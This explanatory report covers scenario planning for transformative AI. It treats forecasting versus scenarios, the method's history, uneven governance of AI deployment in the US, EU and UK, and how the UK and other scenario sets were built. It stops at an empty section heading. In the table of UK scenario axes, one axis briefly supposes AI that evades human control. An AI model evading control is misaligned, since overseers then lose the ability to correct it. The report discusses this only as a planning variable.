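# Scenario planning for transformative AI when its economic use is unevenly governed

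## Scenario planning and how it differs from forecasting

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can forecast the future with confidence. Planners write several plausible, internally consistent accounts of how events might unfold, then assess how a decision would turn out in each. Military analysts developed the method during the Cold War, oil companies adopted it around 1970, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence.

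A government in December 2026 has to choose labour, tax and safety policies that will still be running in 2030, without knowing how capable AI will be by then or what people will be using it for. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures, ranging from one where AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks to one where it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Knowing how capable AI will be would not be enough to choose policies, because two of the futures assume the same level, with AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work, new roles appear and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, people drop out of most tasks, many workers lose their jobs and the profits go largely overseas. A tax system that draws mainly on wages would probably raise enough revenue in Augmented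 Growth but fall short in Transformation Economy.

### Prediction, forecast, scenario and deep uncertainty

A prediction states what will happen. A forecast states how likely an outcome is, in a form that somebody can later score. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future; its author states the assumptions and usually attaches no probability. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Take the question of what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) will do to bookkeeping:

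- As a prediction: by the end of 2030, AI agents will do most of the bookkeeping that British firms now pay people to do.
- As a forecast: there is a 35 per cent chance that they will.
- As a scenario: suppose that agents become reliable enough for bookkeeping in 2028, that competition on price pushes firms to adopt them, and that no rule requires a person to check the accounts. Firms then stop hiring trainees, fees fall, and by 2030 the profession has lost the junior jobs in which it used to train its senior people.
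- As a case of deep uncertainty: one economist expects cheap bookkeeping to raise demand for accountants and another expects it to replace them. Neither can defend a probability, and they also disagree about whether lower fees would make up for the lost jobs.

Events can prove the prediction wrong. They cannot refute a single forecast of 35 per cent, but the forecast can still be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The bookkeeping forecast would score 0.42 if the event happened and 0.12 if it did not, while someone who answers 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25. The scenario cannot be scored this way because it has no probability, but a critic can challenge its assumptions or the steps that lead from them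 to the result.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), from the American research organisation RAND, gives a fuller definition of deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, which model describes the forces at work, what probabilities to put on the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. The two economists disagree on all three. In *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made a similar point about gambling. A bettor can work out the odds for fair dice, but odds mean little to someone who does not know how many dice there are or what counts as winning.

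Ordinary decision analysis needs those odds. The analyst multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each policy and picks the policy with the highest total. Suppose a wage-insurance scheme would bring a net gain of £10 billion if AI displaces many workers and a net loss of £4 billion if it does not. If p is the probability of displacement, the scheme is worth having on average when 10p > 4(1 − p), or when p is above about 29 per cent. Two advisers who put p at 15 per cent and 50 per cent would therefore make opposite recommendations from the same calculation. Lempert and colleagues add that the parties have a motive to choose whatever probabilities favour the policy they already want.

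The record of AI forecasting is not encouraging. Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI strategy, cites a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which is only modestly better than answering 50 per cent every time. Expert opinion also changes quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It also cites a 2025 survey on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

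Scenario planning still uses forecasts. Sarma and colleagues find that trends such as computing power and investment do help predict AI progress, and they advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising policy around a single date. Scenarios can in turn guide forecasters. Convergence Analysis points out that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, and planners must then judge which group is more likely. Scenario planning therefore postpones the argument about probabilities and narrows it to the questions that affect a decision.

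### Transformative AI, deployment and the state of AI in December 2026

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and report that forecasters often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by ability rather than effect, as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

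Deployment comes between an AI system's ability and its effect. It means putting the system to use in firms, markets, public services or households. The delay can be long or short. Factories in the United States took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against confusing dates for different events. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, and some from the time that deployment takes.

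METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that leading models can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science gives METR's figures as roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. By December 2026, the strongest models often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI, but it has not yet changed the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

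### How the method developed

Herman Kahn worked on the threat of nuclear war at RAND and later founded the Hudson Institute (Linda Hall Library, *Herman Kahn*, 2022). In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described scenarios as attempts to set out a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. He valued them because they made analysts work through details they could skip in abstract discussion, and because they weakened "carry-over" thinking, his term for the habit of treating the future as the present with small changes. Critics objected that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises, and that scenarios remote from reality would mislead people. Kahn replied that a planner's job is to study what can go wrong. He added that nobody can be sure how far a scenario departs from the future, and in any case he did not offer scenarios as predictions.

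Scenario planning began to move from nuclear defence into corporate planning in the late 1960s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces this move through the archives. Royal Dutch/Shell is the famous case, and Pierre Wack, who led much of the work there, gave a first-hand account in *Scenarios* (1985). Wack first experimented at Shell's French company with a grid of two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open up its oil market or leave it as it was. He found the four resulting scenarios of little use because they led only to obvious, conflicting strategies. He made more progress by separating what was uncertain from what past events had already determined. In his example, an observer who sees heavy rain on the upper Ganges knows that something extraordinary will happen downstream within days.

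For oil, this meant studying what each producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground just as demand for imports was climbing. In September 1972 Wack and his colleagues showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three began with a supply disruption around 1975. The other three described ways of avoiding one, and the planners meant them to look implausible. One of these required three things at once: large finds in every oil province, producers willing to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the warning before the embargo of October 1973, which persuaded the rest.

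The Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. That fits Wack's aim of changing how managers understood their business, but it fits the content of his 1973 scenarios less well. By then his team was certain the disruption would come and unsure only of its date and size, so Shell's best-known success owed a good deal to a correct prediction.

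Planners kept using the two-by-two grid even though Wack was disappointed with it. They choose two very important factors that are hard to predict, take two extremes of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, note that researchers have called this the standard approach, although practitioners interpret it in very different ways.

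Lempert and colleagues made the more basic objection that any choice of three or four stories is arbitrary, and that once the stories exist, the method offers no systematic way to compare policies. Their alternative, robust decision making, grew out of work at RAND that Lempert and Popper date to the early 1990s, on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's transition to market economies. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, and analysts search for policies that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of them. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as using computing power to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

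The word "scenario" has come to mean different things. In robust decision making, a scenario combines one guess about how the world works with one choice of policy. The Government Office for Science leaves new UK government action out of its AI scenarios so that officials have a baseline against which to test their options. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found scholars openly admitting their confusion about the term. Anyone comparing two sets of AI scenarios should first check whether each set includes policy choices.

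### Four uses of scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends its AI scenarios for challenging orthodox thinking, stress-testing policies, contingency planning and early warning.

Shell's planners challenged the assumptions behind the company's existing plan by listing the three miracles that would all have to happen for it to work. A finance ministry could do the same with a projection of income-tax receipts for 2030 by listing what must be true of AI, employers and wages for the projection to hold.

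The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) provides a simple grid for stress-testing policies. Officials list policy options down the side and scenarios across the top, then mark each cell "robust", "modify" or "will not work". They might mark a retraining scheme funded by a payroll tax "robust" in the mildest UK scenario, Slow Burn, where AI displaces workers only in certain sectors and roles. They might mark it "modify" in Transformation Economy, because more people would need retraining while the payroll funding it shrank.

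Contingency planning means preparing a response without yet carrying it out. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat the early arrival of AGI the same way. According to Lempert and colleagues, this kind of preparation helped Shell react more nimbly when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, because its managers had already thought through a scenario in which that happened.

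For early warning, planners need to choose in advance the signs that would show which scenario is happening. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI: systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. If either occurred, planners would have to revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. Models were already finishing day-long tasks in December 2026, so projects of several weeks no longer look remote.

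### Scenarios that explore and scenarios that recommend

Kahn also distinguished extrapolative scenarios, in which the analyst follows present tendencies forward, from normative ones, in which the analyst starts from a future worth reaching or avoiding and asks what events could lead there. The UK's AI scenarios are exploratory and forward-looking. Convergence Analysis also proposes working backwards from "theories of victory", descriptions of how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe. A scenario's form matters too, because readers can easily mistake a single timeline for a prediction, whatever its author intended. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that has built its own AI scenarios, contrasts many-branched sets of scenarios with Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 story that follows one detailed timeline.

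A recommendation based on scenarios can depend on a judgement about how likely they are, as two sets of environmental scenarios described by Lempert and colleagues show. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published 40 emissions scenarios in four families and recommended no policy. The Global Scenarios Group, an international group of scholars, sorted its futures into Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transition, and used them to argue for an early change in social values. Its argument relied on the judgement that Conventional Worlds might hold with luck, but that Barbarization would probably follow if it failed. A reader who doubts that judgement has little reason to accept the recommendation. The climate panel avoided such judgements, but its set was still not neutral, because it was a consensus document of the United Nations and contained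 no deeply unpleasant futures.

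## What uneven governance of deployment means

Governance of deployment covers who may use AI models, for which tasks, with what duties, and who pays when something goes wrong. It is distinct from governance of development, which covers how companies train models, test them for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Cars are governed in roughly the same way, since an agency that approves a new car for sale does not set speed limits, license taxis or help taxi drivers whose work disappears. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that EU law similarly has separate categories for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them.

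Some governance of deployment concerns safety. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country's resilience to AI accidents depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson deliberately leaves out who benefits from AI and who loses out. A hospital's AI scheduling system, for example, could be safe and still put half the administrators out of work. Such effects fall under oversight of economic use, meaning the rules and institutions that govern how firms and public bodies use AI in work, markets and services, and who gains from it.

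Governance is uneven when it is strong for some risks, sectors, places or stages of an AI system's life and weak for others. It can be uneven in at least five ways:

- Catastrophic risks against economic effects: three bills before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. By contrast, the six bills on AI and jobs that members introduced in the year to 15 March 2026 deal mainly with statistics and training, as GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* shows.
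- The release of a model against its later use: some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that the developer then loses control. A rule that binds only the developer at release does little about a firm that downloads the model a year later.
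- Public products against use inside AI companies: the US government's voluntary framework gives it access to advanced models before release. A company that keeps a model for its own staff may never reach that point. Yet internal use matters, because AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", in the words of a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute that Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces.
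- One sector against another: the EU AI Act treats software that marks exams as high-risk, but not software that sets supermarket prices.
- One country or state against another: ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counted three US states with frontier safety laws in August 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The other states had no equivalent.

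### The United States

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a framework for giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The legal journal Just Security notes that the order calls the framework voluntary, disclaims mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would permit it. The order is also narrow. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the order's subject as the cybersecurity risks of advanced models.

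The government soon went further than the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to the AI company Anthropic's two most advanced models. The controls forced Anthropic to remove public access to both, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report. The administration also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

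According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October, outsiders still could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could share a covered model with other governments. The White House's SI Force has since also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report.

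Nothing the government has made public about the framework covers jobs, taxation or the distribution of gains. The framework can still affect market power. When only vetted partners may use a new model, they get a head start on their rivals, and a developer that has to withdraw a product may permanently lose customers. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't check whether officials consider these effects.

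Congress has been slower. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By December the debate centred on three frontier bills, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. They differ in how much they would require:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
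- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally, as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

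*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, gives the sponsors' description of the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states may build on. It is the frontier AI bill most likely to affect the wider economy, though only indirectly, because the regulator could require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Slower progress would give workers and employers more time to adjust, but the bill's main provisions include nothing to help them do so.

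An earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, went further into employment. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released it as a discussion draft on 4 June, and it explicitly separates development from deployment. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would set one federal baseline for developing frontier models and largely leave deployment to the states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would block state laws on model development for three years and require disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI. A firm that disclosed its layoffs could still go ahead with them. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, written for employers, says the draft would affect how they treat workers who raise concerns about AI.

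The six bills on AI and jobs are similarly modest. They would improve data on how AI affects workers and support training through pilots, grants and tax credits for employers. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI, and whether training schemes could grow fast enough if job losses came suddenly. It would like stronger unemployment insurance and plans for a drastic change in the labour market. The Economic Policy Institute published a letter to Congress that instead calls for guardrails on how employers use AI.

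### The European Union

The EU AI Act deals with work more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if an employer uses it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor their performance. Providers of these systems must manage risks and keep technical documentation. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs, and inform workers and their representatives before using it.

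None of those duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin (2026) reports, six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services
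- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products

Other parts of the Act went ahead. According to ComplexDiscovery, the general application date and the start of the EU AI Office's enforcement role both stayed at 2 August 2026. A ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. But the Digital Omnibus weakened one general duty that affects workplaces. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to support improvement in that understanding. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the European Trade Union Confederation's complaint that the Act already had few references to the workplace.

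Even when they apply in full, the Act's employment duties will govern how firms treat the people they hire and manage, but will not affect how many people firms need. A motor insurer that uses AI to rank applicants for claims-handling jobs will have to comply, while a competitor that gives the claims to AI and hires nobody will owe none of these duties. The Act leaves market power to competition law, and taxation mostly to the member states.

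### The United Kingdom

The UK has put international principles before a bill of its own. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

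- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government promised to pass a cyber security bill but announced no AI bill. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham calls the principles the start of a conversation.

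The announcement explains the last guardrail as building AI for science and medicine and keeping it away from bad actors. The guardrail does not cover the distribution of gains, though its wording might suggest that. Burnham hopes that AI will create good jobs, but the plan contains no measures on employment, taxation or market power.

The table sets out what the main provisions of each measure cover.

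| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Jobs | Market power | Taxation and distribution of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release framework | In use, unpublished | Nothing known | Side effects only | Nothing known |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Proposed | No | Side effects only | No |
| Six US bills on AI and jobs | Introduced | Data and training | No | Tax credits for training |
| EU AI Act, employment duties | Adopted, apply from 2 December 2027 | Treatment of applicants and staff | No | No |
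| UK guardrails | Proposed for international agreement | No | No | A general aim of public benefit |

### Hard cases

Suppose a country licenses every frontier model but has no rules on workplace automation. The United States would come close to this if Congress passed the MONITOR Act and nothing else. Regulators could stop a dangerous release, but a bank could use an approved model to close its back office without having to explain why to the regulator. Labelling the country "well governed" or "weakly governed" would hide either the job losses or the regulators' considerable power over developers. Licensing could even make the economic side worse, because if only a few large companies can afford to comply, the licence protects them from new competitors.

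A strict law that nobody enforces is harder to classify. A legislature can adopt a law years before it applies, and the law can apply for years before anyone enforces it. The EU has adopted duties on AI in employment that do not yet apply to employers. Enforcing them will require working national authorities, and by March 2026 not all 27 member states had designated theirs, according to ActuIA. The postponed law may still have some effect, because a company designing recruitment software in 2026 knows that its customers will have to comply by the end of 2027. The US framework presents the reverse problem. No statute requires a licence, yet the government has kept finished models off the market. Comparing only the statutes would therefore make American oversight of model releases look almost nonexistent.

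Many older laws also apply to AI without mentioning it. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, already restricts significant decisions about people that a machine makes alone, so automated hiring in Europe is subject to some rules even before December 2027. In Great Britain, an employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult staff representatives, whether or not AI is the cause. Larger American employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Negligence law can make a firm pay for harm that its AI system causes, and competition law forbids rivals to fix prices, including through shared software. New AI legislation need not displace such laws. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act would leave state laws of general applicability alone.

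A country without an AI law therefore still has some oversight of AI in the economy. But the old laws also have gaps, and the bookkeeping scenario in the previous section falls into one of them. The firms in it stop hiring trainees but dismiss nobody, so they have no redundancies to consult on and no layoffs to announce. Discrimination law hardly matters either, because there are no applicants to reject. Tax law does apply, but a tax system that relies on wages could raise too little, as in the UK's Transformation Economy scenario.

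"Weak oversight" means little until somebody states who oversees what. In Britain, the AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, employment tribunals hear redundancy claims, the Competition and Markets Authority investigates monopolies, and the Treasury designs taxes. The institute could evaluate models very well while the Treasury had no plan for falling income-tax receipts. A more specific scenario for 2030 could assume that the US Commerce Department reviews every frontier release, that no agency limits the replacement of staff by AI, that European authorities rarely inspect employers, and that governments still raise most of their revenue from wages. Critics can challenge each assumption separately, and planners can change one to see whether a policy still works.

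## How a set of AI scenarios is built

To build a set of scenarios, planners choose a few factors to vary, combine their possible values and discard the inconsistent combinations. Each step removes some futures, and nobody tests policies against those. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) followed this process in 2023 and again in 2026.

### The UK method of 2023

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the first set. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. The team worked quickly so that the scenarios could feed into the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and it warned that it might have missed evidence as a result. It followed four steps:

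1. Choose the critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both very important for the future of AI and very hard to predict. Research and workshops produced 27 candidates, which the team grouped into five.
2. Turn each uncertainty into an axis with two extreme outcomes, both plausible by 2030.
3. Combine the extremes and narrow the result. Five axes with two ends each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The team tested every extreme against every other and struck out combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick a final five that were diverse and interesting.
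4. Write a full narrative for each of the five, putting back the detail that two extremes leave out.

The axes were:

- Capability: gradual improvement under human oversight, or early artificial general intelligence that acts without human input
- Ownership, access and constraints: mainly large technology companies, or many start-ups and open-source developers
- Safety: safety measures keep pace with AI, or fall behind
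- Level and distribution of use: AI is part of many daily activities, or of few
- Geopolitical context: countries share resources and align their rules, or withhold resources and diverge

The team also listed developments it considered fairly certain, such as further gains in capability, and assumed them in all five scenarios. Wack had also separated such developments from uncertain ones at Shell.

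GO-Science describes the two-ended axes as unrealistic but necessary to reach a manageable number of scenarios. The axes also group developments that could occur separately. The "higher use" end combines widespread AI with public approval, businesses that disclose where they use AI, and a government that asks for the public's views. Taken literally, this axis excludes AI that is widely used but widely resented. One of the finished scenarios describes almost exactly that, but only because its writers departed from the axis in the last step.

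The vote removed eight combinations that had already passed the consistency check. Because the vote was based on how interesting the combinations were, not how plausible, some of the eight may have been more likely than the ones that won.

### Checking combinations for consistency

The narrowing step comes from morphological analysis, which Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reports that engineers, forecasters and policy analysts have used it since.

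The method saves work mainly by having planners judge pairs of outcomes instead of whole futures. Five axes with two ends each form ten pairs of axes, and each pair has four combinations of ends, so planners make 40 judgements. Rejecting one pair of outcomes removes every future that contains it, which is a quarter of the total, or 8 of 32. The method saves more work on larger problems, since six axes with five positions each give 15,625 futures but only 375 pairs of outcomes.

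Rejecting a pair removes every combination that contains it, so in a large set a few doubtful judgements can eliminate most of the futures that somebody might have wanted to examine. Suppose reviewers reject one pair in twenty at random. A combination on five axes contains 10 pairs, so about 60 per cent of combinations would survive (0.95¹⁰). A combination on nine axes contains 36 pairs, and only about 16 per cent would survive. The UK check removed 59 per cent of the combinations. Ritchey (2022) reports in *General Morphological Analysis* that a typical check can remove 90 or even 99 per cent.

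Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for rejecting a pair:

- Logical: the two outcomes contradict each other. AI cannot replace most office workers in an economy where no office uses it.
- Empirical: the two outcomes could occur together in principle, but planners judge this highly improbable in practice.
- Normative: planners exclude the pair because of values or policy. Ritchey wants them to use this ground with care and to label it clearly.

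The Centre for Future Generations applied the same method to nine yes-or-no factors, and its exclusions show how much judgement the second ground involves. It excluded any arms race between the United States and China in which AI could not yet speed up AI research, because it thought governments would then have too little reason to race. That is disputable, since the nuclear arms race needed no self-accelerating technology. The centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available but not misused on a large scale. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted fewer scenarios. The centre was open about this choice, but a reader who sees only the finished stories could easily conclude that open models always lead to disaster.

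### The revision of 2026

For the second set, the Government Office for Science kept the five uncertainties with small changes, added a sixth and scored each from 1 to 5. The table gives the axes and the scores of the five scenarios.

| Axis, from 1 to 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: from struggling with long, open-ended tasks to outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
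| Distribution and model access: from a few companies and countries to many | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: from severe misuse and AI that evades control to AI that acts as intended | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption: from use in certain tasks and sectors to use throughout the economy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement: from mainly assisting workers to mainly replacing them | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
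| Global cooperation: from rivalry and conflict to shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. The scores are also judgements rather than measurements. Slow Burn has a 3 for access in the scenario itself but a 2 in an annex that lists the changes since 2023.

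The sixth axis is labour displacement, which the 2023 set had treated as part of adoption. The team separated the two to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, so that axis alone would not distinguish them, even though AI mostly assists workers in Augmented Growth and mostly replaces them in Take-Off.

The axes still affect one another, even though the team separated them. The team raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario that became Transformation Economy, because AI could hardly displace workers on that scale unless a great many firms used it. It also recorded how each uncertainty tends to affect the others. One link that matters for uneven governance is that better security could increase labour displacement, because organisations would probably give secure AI more autonomy and supervise it less. A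 government that succeeded at AI safety might then face a larger employment problem than one that failed. The office treats this as a tendency, not a rule, since Take-Off combines the worst security with the most displacement.

Every scenario in the table with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4, so none describes capable AI that is little used. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to wider use, and that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could prevent this. A department that wants to prepare for very capable AI that most employers do not adopt will have to write its own scenario.

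### Why the UK scenarios leave out UK policy

Both sets are baselines that assume no new action by the UK government. If a scenario already included a large national retraining programme, a department testing its own scheme against it would find few people left to retrain, and might wrongly decide that the scheme was useless.

Under this rule, the first set of scenarios could not include government action. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought a good outcome would require such action, so the team deliberately left out largely benign futures. The 2026 team added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

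A baseline without new UK policy still includes a good deal of government involvement. In Take-Off, the US government controls access to the most advanced systems through a partnership with the leading companies. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries agree safety standards, which would seem to require a British decision because the UK is one of the Five Eyes. Existing law also stays in force and helps keep people involved in some kinds of work.

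Oversight of economic use varies much less. For the scenarios with more adoption and displacement, the Government Office for Science assumes that regulation, major redistribution such as a universal basic income, and public backlash have not prevented firms from adopting AI. It adds that this is "true for all scenarios". The assumption is reasonable for a baseline, and readers can still use the scenarios to test a redistribution policy. But no scenario has the same AI as Transformation Economy under strong oversight, so readers cannot tell how much of the damage in that scenario comes from weak oversight.

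### What other choices of axes leave out

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only AI capability. Its four trajectories are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. It scores each on nine indicators, from language to robotic intelligence, using a five-level scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. By 2030, the scores are unchanged in Progress Stalls, while in Progress Accelerates they reach 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two that concern physical work. The paper assigns no probabilities. Eight variants cover cases where some abilities develop faster than others, such as AI that is very capable but works only in digital environments.

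A ministry can combine these trajectories with its own assumptions about jobs or schools, which is harder when a scenario already specifies a complete economy. But the paper treats policy and adoption mainly as possible causes of faster or slower progress. Hobbs and colleagues allow Progress Stalls to result from technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution or policy. A labour ministry would need to know which, because employers could go on installing existing AI if the cause were technical, but might not dare to if it were public caution.

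The capability axis also goes out of date fastest. The paper uses information up to October 2025. In its stall scenario, AI in mid-2030 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take people about four hours. METR already put that task length at 12 hours in February 2026. AI progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the paper describes.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, looking for ones that could change major decisions and did not simply follow from one another. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, which the team reduced to about ten narratives and developed into five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre's *The future of AI* places the finished scenarios on two axes: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor develops the most advanced AI or several compete. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues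 (2025) caution in *Advanced AI* that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

This map suits questions about power, but it leaves out jobs. The centre considered including job loss, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI, but dropped it as "downstream", meaning that it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It dropped rapid uptake for a similar reason. The UK team did include AI's effects on employment, which differ greatly between its Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios even though AI is equally capable in both. If that difference is possible, job loss depends on more than AI's capability.

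One of the nine factors is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict the development of the most advanced models. None of the factors concerns how firms use AI or who gains from it. Combinations of factors can therefore differ in how AI development is governed, but a scenario includes oversight of economic use only if its writers think to add it.

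The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) deals only with employment, and its scenarios vary along two axes, the advance of AI and the development of talent. The most favourable scenario combines rapid breakthroughs with a workforce that is widely ready to use AI. With only these two axes, any difference between scenarios that isn't due to technology must be due to workers' skills, so training is bound to look decisive. Neither axis covers ownership, although a country could train its workers well and still see the profits go to foreign shareholders.

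Some planners don't use axes. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* draws on 20 earlier insights to write four scenarios, each with its own theme. In Algorithms in the Shadows, institutions have rushed to deploy unreliable AI and people cannot get mistakes corrected. None of the other sets deliberately centres a scenario on weak accountability. Automation is the theme of a separate scenario, though, and no scenario combines the same AI with strong accountability. Readers can see what weak accountability might feel like, but they can't judge how much of the harm better rules would prevent.

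### An illustration with sixteen combinations

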